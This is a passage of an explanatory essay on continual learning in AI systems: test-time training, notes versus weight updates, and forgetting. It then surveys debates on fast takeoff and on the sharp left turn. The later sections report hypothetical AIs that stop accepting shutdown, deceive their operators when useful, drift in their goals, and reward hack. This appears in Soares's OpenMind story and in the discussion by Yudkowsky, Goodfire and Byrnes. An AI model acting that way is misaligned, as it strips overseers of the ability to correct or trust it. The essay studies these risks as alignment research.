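where *R* is the score of an attempt and a larger β gives more weight to exceptional ones. Suppose one approach always scores 1, and another scores 2 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has the better average, 1 against 0.02. But with β at 10, *J* is 10 for the safe approach and 15.4 for the long shot, so training favours the long shot. This is sensible if you need one record-breaking answer and will never use the model again. It also means that the final weights may be worse than the original ones for almost any other purpose. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say plainly that they aim to solve one problem, and that they don't need the model to generalise.

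The method set several records. In a contest to speed up a calculation on graphics chips, its program took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, while the best human entry took 1,371. The method also lowered the upper bound in a problem that Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It didn't beat the best human program in a second chip contest.

The researchers also ran the first contest with parts of the method switched off. The table gives the best running time in microseconds, so lower is better.

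| | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 | 5,274 |
| Attempts can start from saved solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Updating the weights alone did almost nothing, and most of the gain came from saved solutions. But the method beat the best human program only when it used both.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether better notes could replace the weight updates. They kept the search unchanged but froze the weights. At regular intervals, the model wrote down practical lessons, such as why its programs had failed, and the ideas behind changes that had raised the score. It received the lessons in later attempts, and in half of those attempts it was also told to apply one of the ideas. Each run began with empty notes.

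The notes led to better solutions than weight updates in every comparison, across five mathematical problems and three models. Where the researchers measured computation, the notes used 83% to 85% less. On two problems, they also combined notes with weight updates. The combination did worse than notes alone on both problems, and on one it did worse than using neither. The same model wrote the solutions and the notes, so training it to write high-scoring solutions may have made it worse at writing notes.

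Some of the margins are tiny. On the Erdős problem with the smallest model, notes reached 0.380927 and weight updates 0.380932. Liu and colleagues took the weight-update scores from earlier papers, and for one of the two search systems they ran their own method with a single random seed. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that weights can do what context can't. Defenders of that view can reply that the runs were short and that the solutions mostly combined optimisation techniques the models already knew. In Byrnes's terms, the models didn't have to learn chemistry from scratch. AlphaProof's much longer training did achieve what extra search couldn't, but its researchers didn't test whether notes could do the same.

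In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small model sets the strategy by proposing changes, and a much larger model with fixed weights turns them into working solutions. Only the small model learns from the scores, which avoids the cost of training the large one.

TTT-Discover needs a score that can rise gradually. If a checker only passes or fails an answer, every attempt before the first success scores zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof avoids this by using variants of the target problem, some of which are easy enough to prove.

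A score can also rise without the solution becoming more useful. TTT-Discover set one of its records in cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising the benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on data it hadn't trained on. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insight. The organisers of the chip contest noticed that the winning program stored numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could make the calculation unstable in full-scale use.

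### Forgetting

A model that kept its changes from one task to the next would run into catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have known about it for over 35 years, and Transformer's overview *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) describes it as no less of a problem in large language models.

A model with two weights shows how learning a new fact can damage an old one. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, both weights are 1, and it has correctly learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Training it on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3, changes only *w*₁, because *x*₂ is zero. Once *w*₁ rises to 3, the model gets the new fact right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both facts, but training on the new fact alone can't reach them because it never changes *w*₂.

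One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the small model, this leads to 3 and −1. Similarly, a tenth of every AlphaProof training batch comes from proofs that people wrote. For a language model, thorough replay would mean repeating much of its original training text with every lesson.

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, makes it harder to change the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

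$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

where *F*ᵢ estimates how important weight *i* was before and λ sets how strongly to protect it. In the small model, with λ and both importances at 1, *w*₁ stops at 2. The new fact then gives 2 when it should give 3, and the old one gives 3 when it should give 2. This approach limits the damage, but it can miss a solution that fits everything. Developers can also add new weights for each new skill, but then the network keeps growing.

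These methods can work well when the task is narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations, in a setting where the factory couldn't keep all its old sensor readings. The measures of maintenance cost were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives. But this system learned one task from data the factory supplied, whereas an open-ended learner would have to generate much of its own data.

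Google's Nested Learning is closer to language models. Parts of the network that change quickly track the immediate context, while parts that change slowly hold stable patterns. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, a prototype predicted text better than a standard design, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says the results don't solve forgetting.

### A proposal for autonomous learning

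Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that better fixes for forgetting won't be enough. They write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, because people do the learning for them. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from text prediction to reinforcement learning, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. By contrast, a toddler with a new toy decides without help whether to experiment, watch another child or ask an adult.

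They blame three obstacles. Researchers study learning from observation and learning from action separately, control over learning comes from outside the machine, and nobody has a good way to build an integrated system at scale. Their design has a System A, which learns by predicting what it observes, and a System B, which learns by acting and seeing what happens. System A gives B a model of the world to plan with, and B's actions produce more useful data for A. A controller, System M, monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to decide what to attend to, when to act and when to replay old memories.

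Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M should be fixed from the start, as instincts are. An outer process resembling evolution would search for a good System M by adjusting it and the starting state of the other two systems, while an inner process would resemble an individual's lifetime of learning. The search would take a lot of computation, since every candidate would need something like a lifetime of learning before anyone could tell how good it was.

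They call the design a blueprint and report no experiments with it. AlphaProof already has a simple controller of this type, though. It picks problems that it solves only some of the time, drops those it has mastered, and allows more search for those that remain unsolved. Its designers wrote these rules for a single subject with a perfect checker. System M would have to work without a perfect checker, and prediction error is a weaker guide in fields where a wrong idea may never produce a failed prediction. The design includes learning through imagination, which is the closest it comes to Byrnes's mathematicians, but most of it concerns machines that learn by interacting with the physical world.

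### Deployed systems in late 2026

Some people expected faster progress. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered continual learning a major obstacle. By June 2026, according to Dwarkesh Podcast, optimists were arguing that models may not need it.

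Developers also have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Goodhart told IBM that companies build trust this way: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning might behave differently for each customer, and its developers would have to keep retesting it, including for changes in its goals.

Models may eventually find more direct ways than training to change weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators had GPT-6 Astra correct a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same.

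For now, what models learn in use reaches their weights mainly through new versions, and developers decide what goes into those. Sullivan (2026) calculates in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September, though many were cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier ones. OpenAI's interval grew from 46 days to 51. Models are also doing more of the work that goes into their successors. Anthropic says that by August its Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research and development and contributing to more than 90%.

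## Whether the ability would arrive suddenly or by degrees

If lasting learning improves the way other AI abilities have, each new model would retain a little more than the last, and people would have years to adjust. Byrnes expects a much more sudden change, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new kind of algorithm could go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and conceivably within a single training run. Superintelligence means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. "Foom" is an old nickname for a very rapid rise to it.

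### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes describes the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as one learning algorithm, built from about 100 million copies of a small unit, that starts out random and learns to see, talk, do physics and run companies. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the unit's six or so layers do, but none has led to a simulation that does anything impressive. For readers who doubt this picture, he adds that the whole brain's design has to fit in the rather small genome. On this view, a fairly compact algorithm for general intelligence exists, and AI researchers haven't found it.

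Byrnes thinks nobody would need to do research to adapt such an algorithm to a field like industrial design. He argues that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to take up industrial design can just learn it. Many economists, by contrast, assume that people will have to do a lot of research to adapt AI to such a field, and those who expect language models to become generally intelligent reply that AIs will do that research.

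He argues for some of his claims and merely states others.

| Claim | Support he gives in the post |
|---|---|
| A far more powerful learning algorithm exists | The human brain |
| Language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add | None; he says he won't argue for it there |
| Training to human level needs about one gaming graphics chip | None; he refers readers to an older post |
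| 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive results from superintelligence | An argument, though the number is a guess |
| That stage takes 0 to 2 years | Follows from the two claims above |
| The new algorithm arrives in 5 to 25 years | Historical comparisons, with "who knows" attached |

Byrnes's case depends mostly on his claim about research time. His upper figure is 30 person-years, which is two years' work for a team of 15. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, assumes millions of person-years for the same stage.

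Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings them close to human knowledge quickly and then stops helping. Brains learn differently, as shown by children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on text without grammar would never produce grammar. A system that learned like a brain would have to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and Byrnes expects that whatever gets it to human level will take it further with little more than extra training.

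His estimate is small partly because he starts counting when the new method does impressive things that existing AI can't. Language models can already do a lot, and the better they get, the closer to superintelligence a rival method has to be before anyone notices it. So 30 person-years could be right even if the method needed decades of obscure work beforehand.

Byrnes also thinks a fast rise doesn't require AI that improves itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff in 2014 with a rough formula:

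$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models, including the AI 2027 team, assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems doing research will increase the effort faster than recalcitrance rises. Byrnes assumes that recalcitrance will be low for the new algorithm, so a small human team could move just as quickly.

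He expects training to need at least 1,000 times less computing power than language models did in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be at most about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would finish that many operations in 23 days, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks. One gaming chip, at roughly a tenth of an H100's speed, would need more than six years, so the gaming-chip version of his claim requires an algorithm that uses far less computation.

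One commenter estimated the brain's lifetime computation at 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at about $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 in 2030. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so Byrnes's conclusion that governments couldn't control the technology by watching giant data centres would hold even if his estimate were much too low. This assumes that one lifetime's computation is the right yardstick, which is uncertain because evolution used vastly more to find the algorithm.

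### Whether weaker versions would come first

In the most detailed reply under the post, a reader called Ryan argued that before anyone had the complete algorithm, somebody would have an inefficient version that needed far more computation than a brain. Developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models wherever that helped. He expected this to produce a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He doubted that a simple core implies quick progress, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it still took years to get this far.

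Ryan also used AlphaZero against Byrnes. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. By his estimate, each tenfold increase in computation moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. The distance from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman program, at 7.5, is 5.5. The computation therefore has to grow by a factor between

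$$10^{5.5/4}\approx 24 \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{5.5/2}\approx 560$$

Ryan rounded this to between 30 and 300. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where AIs match top humans. If that rate held for the whole distance, the factor would be about 38,000.

Even a 38,000-fold increase in computing could happen quickly, depending on the starting point. If the new algorithm first matches a skilled person on five chips, 38,000 times as much computing would take 190,000 chips, and xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 in 2025. A company that already had that many chips could make the whole increase at once, if the algorithm ran well on all of them. If the new algorithm first matches a skilled person only on a large cluster, as Ryan expects, nobody will have 38,000 times more computing, and further progress will have to wait for new chips or better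 algorithms.

Another commenter argued that evolution can only build in small steps that each help the animal, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of perhaps 20 innovations, and an AI with half of them would already be fairly capable. Byrnes replied that the missing parts would keep the system from doing anything impressive, so the world would notice it only when it was nearly finished. A third commenter agreed with Byrnes, pointing out that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copied a finished one part by part might get nothing until the last part went in.

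The steam engine comparison is fair to both sides. If researchers copy the brain, the ability could well appear all at once. But AI companies mostly improve a machine that already works, as the original steam engineers did, and this favours Ryan's view.

Byrnes challenges believers in a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a method do impressive work yet hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't see what it could be. Waiting for experiments is one candidate. A commenter under Pope's essay imagined an AI that designs an experiment in an hour with a 75% chance of success, while a person needs a week and succeeds half the time. If the experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI averages 0.75 successes every 21 days and the person 0.5 every 28 days, so the AI is only twice as productive.

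Byrnes can answer that his experiments would be small, cheap and easy to run in parallel. But if a full training run takes two weeks, only about 50 can be run in succession in two years. His timetable depends heavily on his claim about computing, which he doesn't defend in the post.

### Whether learning could suddenly become efficient

Byrnes's opponent in the 2023 thread doubted that lasting learning deserved special attention. The opponent expected developers to keep using more human text while it was plentiful and took less computation to learn from. The opponent guessed that self-directed learning would need less than 100 times as much computation as learning from text, that this might fall to about five times as much, and that a moderately large project at a company like OpenAI could make it work. A fast takeoff would need a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and the opponent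 saw no reason to expect one here more than anywhere else.

The opponent then offered a thought experiment. Imagine that AI systems suddenly learned as efficiently as people, with much larger memories, and that one token corresponds to one second of experience. Ten trillion tokens of training would then be worth

$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{seconds}}{3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}}\approx 317{,}000\ \text{years}$$

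The opponent conceded that running this training would lead to an extremely fast takeoff, and therefore that human-style learning on existing hardware would be as powerful as Byrnes thinks. The two still disagree about whether AI would close the gap with human learning in one step. A person becomes an expert in about 30 years, so the gap is roughly 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings. If each doubling took a year, there would be a long series of AIs, each learning noticeably faster than the last.

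Developers have since moved towards the situation the opponent described. By 2025 the growth of pretraining had stalled, and companies turned to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They increased the amount of this training step by step over several generations of models, as the opponent would have predicted. This is good evidence for the opponent's view, but only in subjects where answers can be checked.

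The size of the efficiency gap depends on what counts as learning. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving companies need enormous amounts of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes those 30 hours as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining, so the comparison gives no reason to think AI lacks a major ingredient. A critic in the comments agreed the comparison was unfair but said the absence of artificial general intelligence was a separate point.

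The driving argument explains why an AI needs so many examples to learn its first skill, but it explains less well why later skills also take so many. A pretrained model still needs far more examples than an educated person would to get a comparable skill, such as a new programming language, into its weights.

Pope gives a different reason to expect small steps. He argues that humans jumped ahead because culture built abilities billions of times faster than evolution, which was very inefficient. An AI developer could reproduce that jump only by giving a learner inside the system billions of times more optimisation than the training that produced it. Experiments suggest developers would have little reason to do so. One well-known method for teaching networks to learn spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learning than on the outer training, and later researchers got about the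 same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning. Pope also cites OpenAI's report that it predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

This is decent evidence against a billionfold inefficiency in current methods. Byrnes replies that different algorithms have different scaling curves, as researchers found when they compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. Smooth scaling within one design therefore doesn't show how the next would scale. The balance between inner and outer learning could also shift, because by 2025 the leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them. If the models learned from all that use, the inner learner would have more computing than the outer one, though not billions of times more.

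Lasting learning could also arrive through ordinary model releases. A reader suggested to Byrnes that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could train the next model on the results a month later. This would provide 19,000 years of experience per month. Byrnes thinks the model would make mistakes, lock them in through training, and grow more confident in them.

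A commenter in the same exchange explained that training a model on raw experience, meaning unfiltered samples of its own typical output, changes nothing because the model already predicts that output as well as anything can. Any improvement therefore depends on how well someone filters the experience. If the filtering worked, people would get a new system about once a month and could test it before it learned anything more.

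### Small improvements with a sudden effect

An AI's results might improve suddenly even if its ability to learn improves smoothly. One reader of Pope's essay proposed a threshold beyond which a learner can plan its own education. The reader imagined being copied into a computer at age 12, with the whole internet and 1,000 years to study it, and expected the copies to achieve little. Copies made at age 19 might produce something extremely useful, because they could make flexible plans and divide the work sensibly.

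A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each sound result that a system reaches leads, on average, to *r* further sound results. A run that starts with one result will eventually produce

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}\qquad (r<1)$$

A run ends with 2 results when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *r* passes 1, the total has no limit. The first system to pass 1 might be only slightly better than the one before it, yet it keeps producing results after the earlier system would have stopped.

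Growth can still be slow after *r* passes 1. At *r* = 1.01, the number of new results doubles every 70 rounds, which is about 16 months if a round takes a week. At *r* = 2, it doubles every round, or every week. Small increases in *r* would also provide a warning, because runs would produce 10 results and then 100 before they became open-ended, whereas a single advance that took *r* from 0.5 to 2 would provide none. Byrnes and his critics could accept this model and still disagree about how large the steps would be.

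Byrnes has been less definite than *Foom & Doom 1* suggests. Five months earlier, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he left open whether the change would be a big algorithmic advance or a smaller change in how developers train existing systems. He bet that the transition would take perhaps a couple of years rather than happen in a single run, and he cynically expected people to squander that time.

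### How far reinforcement learning can go

Many researchers expect the ability to arrive gradually, because they think more reinforcement learning will be enough to give it to language models. In October 2025, Toby Ord compared the gains from reinforcement learning with those from longer thinking. On a common test of competition mathematics, letting a model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from training took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. So multiplying reinforcement learning by *k* helps about as much as multiplying thinking time by √*k*.

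Developers could afford this at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost. If pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs *x*, the total is 1 + *x*. Raising *x* from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the total by 9%, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 increases it by 82%. Raising it from 1 to 10 takes the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord estimated that companies were close to spending equal amounts on the two, and that an improvement as large as a GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning from there. He concluded that progress from computing power would slow, which lengthens timelines.

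Progress doesn't seem to have slowed the following year. Models went from competition problems to some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's 3-SAT result needed so few tokens that very long thinking can't account for all of it. Ord's calculation covers added computing but not better training methods and data, which probably explain much of the difference. His curves also come mostly from a few tests with checkable answers.

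That last limitation matters to people who want to train models on many more kinds of task. One reader told Byrnes in 2026 that the obvious path to general intelligence was language models plus highly varied reinforcement learning, including tasks that need long stretches of conceptual reasoning. The reader had the impression that reinforcement learning took about 20% of training computation, and imagined raising it to 80% or 95%. Going from 20% to 95% with pretraining unchanged means 76 times more reinforcement learning and 16 times more training in total. By Ord's rule, that would help about as much as giving a model nine times the thinking time, which is useful but hardly transformative. Greater variety might add abilities that Ord's curves don't measure, but someone would have to build the tasks, which the reader regarded as the main bottleneck.

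Another participant agreed with Byrnes that the models of 2026 could not replace researchers in inventing new kinds of AI, but still saw a "smooth-ish" path from those models to dangerous general intelligence, which companies might follow over several years. If so, open-ended learning would emerge from products that millions of people already use, and safety researchers would have earlier versions to study.

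### Chess engines and the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2026 Byrnes took back the word "plateau", which he had used in an April 2023 post about language models. He compared them to chess engines. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, with no sign of a plateau, but chess engines still won't take over the world. He said he should have written that some people expect language models to keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter a great deal. Similarly, a chess engine given a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia would stay at 50% however strong its chess became.

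The correction makes Byrnes's position more consistent with the evidence, but harder to test. Progress in mathematics no longer counts against it, and neither would progress in programming. Byrnes has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to, so critics have no complete list of the tasks he expects the models to stay bad at. *Foom & Doom 1* gives one clear example, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

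Critics often say that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it by now. In 2025, Byrnes conceded that very profitable breakthroughs rarely lie undiscovered for years, but he pointed to wheels on suitcases and to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He added that its proof might turn out to be simple in hindsight, and that companies might have found it by spending billions, but not necessarily. One of his examples no longer holds.

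The Riemann hypothesis still supports Byrnes's narrow point, even after the AI-assisted proof of November 2026. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and more than a century and a half of failure did not mean that a proof was out of reach. The example also supports the critics, because the proof came soon after companies started spending heavily on AI that does mathematics. Companies have spent far more on AI itself without finding Byrnes's algorithm, which is mild evidence that it's harder to find than he thinks or doesn't exist.

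The proof is harder to reconcile with another of his claims, that language models will help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way that Google or a programming library does. By August 2026, Anthropic's models already led enough of its research to make that comparison less convincing. Still, inventing a learning algorithm is much closer to Epoch AI's training-method test, where the models did badly, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that AI could find the missing algorithm. If AI did speed up the search, the algorithm would arrive sooner but no more gradually.

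### Dates, and what would settle it

Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years, counted from June 2025, gives a range of 2030 to 2050. He supports the early end by noting that language models went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years, and the late end only by saying that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time. He repeated the estimate in 2026 and explained that he assumes research will continue much as usual, so someone who expects AI to accelerate research would expect earlier dates.

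AI 2027 named a particular year. Eli Lifland, who worked on it, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that its dates matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still considered the scenario's year one of the most likely. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because a forecast can spread much of its probability over many later years.

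People who think language models will fail have less reason to expect artificial general intelligence soon. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the failure of language models would be a relief, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that experiments using roughly a human lifetime's worth of computation had only just become cheap, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years at about 20% even if current progress stalled.

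One observation that would separate the two views before the ability arrives is how much computing a new method needs when it first beats language models at something important. If it needs a large cluster, Ryan's gradual climb becomes much more likely. If a handful of chips is enough, running the method in existing data centres could turn a modest result into a very large one within months.

A second would come from testing what models retain. Developers could let a model work for a month in a field that has no checker, updating its weights or saving notes as it goes, and then give it and a fresh copy new problems from the same field. If the ability arrives by degrees, the experienced copy's advantage should grow from one release to the next. Byrnes should expect the advantage to stay small for language models and then jump with some other kind of system.

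Byrnes also expects his algorithm to look like an obscure research toy until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so years without any sign of it would be expected whether he is right or wrong. A language model could refute him by building that billion-dollar company. Evidence in his favour could come from small, non-commercial systems, such as one that learns a language from about as much speech as a child hears.

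## Whether an AI's goals would hold as it learns: the sharp left turn debate

However quickly open-ended learning arrives, developers will want to know whether a system that keeps learning will keep the goals they gave it. It could pick up new goals, or keep its original ones and discover ways of pursuing them that nobody wanted. People who predict a sharp left turn expect at least one of these to happen once an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training.

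### Why abilities might outrun goals

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, predicted the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He guessed that some team would eventually train an AI whose abilities carried over so well to new fields that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology and threaten the whole world. He thought it probably wouldn't need explicit training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon even though natural selection hadn't favoured good rocket engineers. At the same time, its alignment would turn out to be shallow.

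Soares illustrated this with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in video games and simulations to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to generalise much further. Its training against wishful thinking still works in the new situations, but it no longer accepts shutdown and is disposed to deceive its operators when that is useful.

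In his view, abilities generalise because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares these lessons to a well that systems slide into. They are useful whatever a system is trying to achieve, so they don't pull its goals in any particular direction. They also undermine some safety training, because a system that plans well will notice that it can achieve most goals only if it stays switched on.

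Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, had given a similar reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022). When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back" when its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. But a goal can match what the trainers want on every test case and differ from it in other cases, and no failed prediction will expose the difference.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives an example. Suppose a model learns from flawed data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it later uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model traces the fault and drops the habit. Now suppose it learns from other flawed data to be nice, but also to make people psychologically dependent on it when it can. The model may notice this about itself, but no simulation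 will fail as a result, so whether it changes depends on the goals it already has.

A simple model shows how much this could matter over a long run. Let *x* be how far a belief or a goal has strayed from where it should be. Each lesson adds a random nudge ε, typically of size σ, and some correction removes a fraction *k* of the existing error:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

If *k* is zero, the typical error after *n* lessons is σ√*n*, which is 100σ after 10,000 lessons. If *k* is above zero, the typical error levels off at

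$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}}$$

With *k* at 0.1, that is about 2.3σ, however long the run. In Yudkowsky's picture, an AI's beliefs are corrected through contact with the world, but its goals are corrected only if people do it. Westover and Khandelwal draw a similar conclusion on Redwood Research's blog. They expect AI systems to become more likely to be misaligned the more often they are modified, because random drift has much the same effect as a tiny reward for misalignment.

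The model is also somewhat reassuring, because a goal's error would level off at about 7σ even if people removed only 1% of it after each lesson. But they would have to detect the error, which OpenMind's staff couldn't do. Soares's story involves no drift, because the fault was there from the start and the tests missed it.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in spreading copies of their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. It gave apes hunger and a sex drive, which helped them spread their genes. Even after humans became clever enough to understand genetics, they kept eating and having sex for other reasons, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

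Pope replied that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution changes a species' genes by roughly one step per generation. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, but in most animals that learning is lost at death. Culture passes some of it on, and even if only one ten-thousandth reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

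AI developers waste far less than evolution did, because they put most of their computing into one large model that keeps what it learned. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that holds no lessons for other car makers.

This describes training well, but what a released model discovers during a run is usually lost when the run ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. A model that retained what it learned would avoid this loss, though the loss is far smaller than the one Pope attributes to evolution.

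Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubted Pope's account of history. Many animals already pass on what they learn without genes. Monkeys, for example, have neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another animal perform it, and these make up about a tenth of the neurons in two brain areas. If passing on learning were so valuable, it would be odd for evolution to have left nearly all the gains untouched. Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been that ideas began to replicate and spread, which started a second evolutionary search with its own objective. That would make a sudden jump look more natural. A commenter answered that these animal channels are far weaker than speech, and that beavers don't build on their parents' dams to make better ones.

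Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argued that evolution does provide some evidence. He reasoned that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, everyone would have counted this against the sharp left turn, so what actually happened must count at least a little in its favour.

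Pope answered in terms of probabilities. Soares thinks some general feature of powerful learning processes produces leaps like ours, and that a leap would be very unlikely without it. Pope thinks the loss of learning at death made the human leap almost certain either way. Suppose you start out 30% confident in Soares's general feature, and let *q* be the chance of a human leap without it. After seeing the leap, your confidence should be

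$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}$$

If *q* is 0.01, this comes to 98%. If *q* is 1, as Pope claims, it stays at 30%. If Pope's account is only half convincing and *q* is 0.5, it rises to 46%. Kulveit's doubts are a good reason to set *q* below 1, so Mowshowitz seems right that humans are some evidence but far from proof.

Pope also denied that modern humans are an example of a trained system going wrong in a new setting. He argued that people today behave differently from ancient humans because their brains learned from different experiences, not because ancient brains were moved to a new environment. Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring, because it means that a system's values depend heavily on the details of what it learns from. An open-ended learner would choose many of its own lessons, so nobody would have settled those details in advance.

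Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism of evolution as an analogy, apart from its neglect of how people select ideas and build on them.

### Ev

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes says he thinks a genome is like an AI's source code, and that training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. So in place of evolution he imagines Ev, an intelligent but not all-knowing demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to spread their genes about as well as they could.

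Ev gives the brain a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives. She adds pain so that people avoid injuries, a taste for sweet food so that they eat it, and a liking for new and beautiful things so that they explore their surroundings. She tests groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people exploring video game landscapes without leaving the house. They eat ice cream and care about the position of Jupiter. Hardly anybody wants to pay to be a sperm donor. People take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and hormonal contraceptives because they dislike how she designed their reproductive systems.

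The drives are the same as before, and her tests were sound for the conditions they covered. The problem is distribution shift, a change that puts a system in situations unlike those in which it learned or passed its tests. Most animals face it when their environment changes, as when the climate cools or a new predator arrives, but humans caused their own by inventing things. Byrnes thinks any open-ended learner would do the same, because each discovery gives it options that its designers never considered. Its abilities would survive the shift, since experiments and logical consistency separate true ideas from false ones in any field, but he knows of nothing comparable that separates good outcomes from bad ones.

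He also sees the changes heading toward things that satisfy innate drives more directly. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl all do this more than anything that existed in Ev's day. In AI this is called reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Byrnes notes that people's strongest values come from social drives that technology can't yet exploit very well, and he worries that AI companions may change this.

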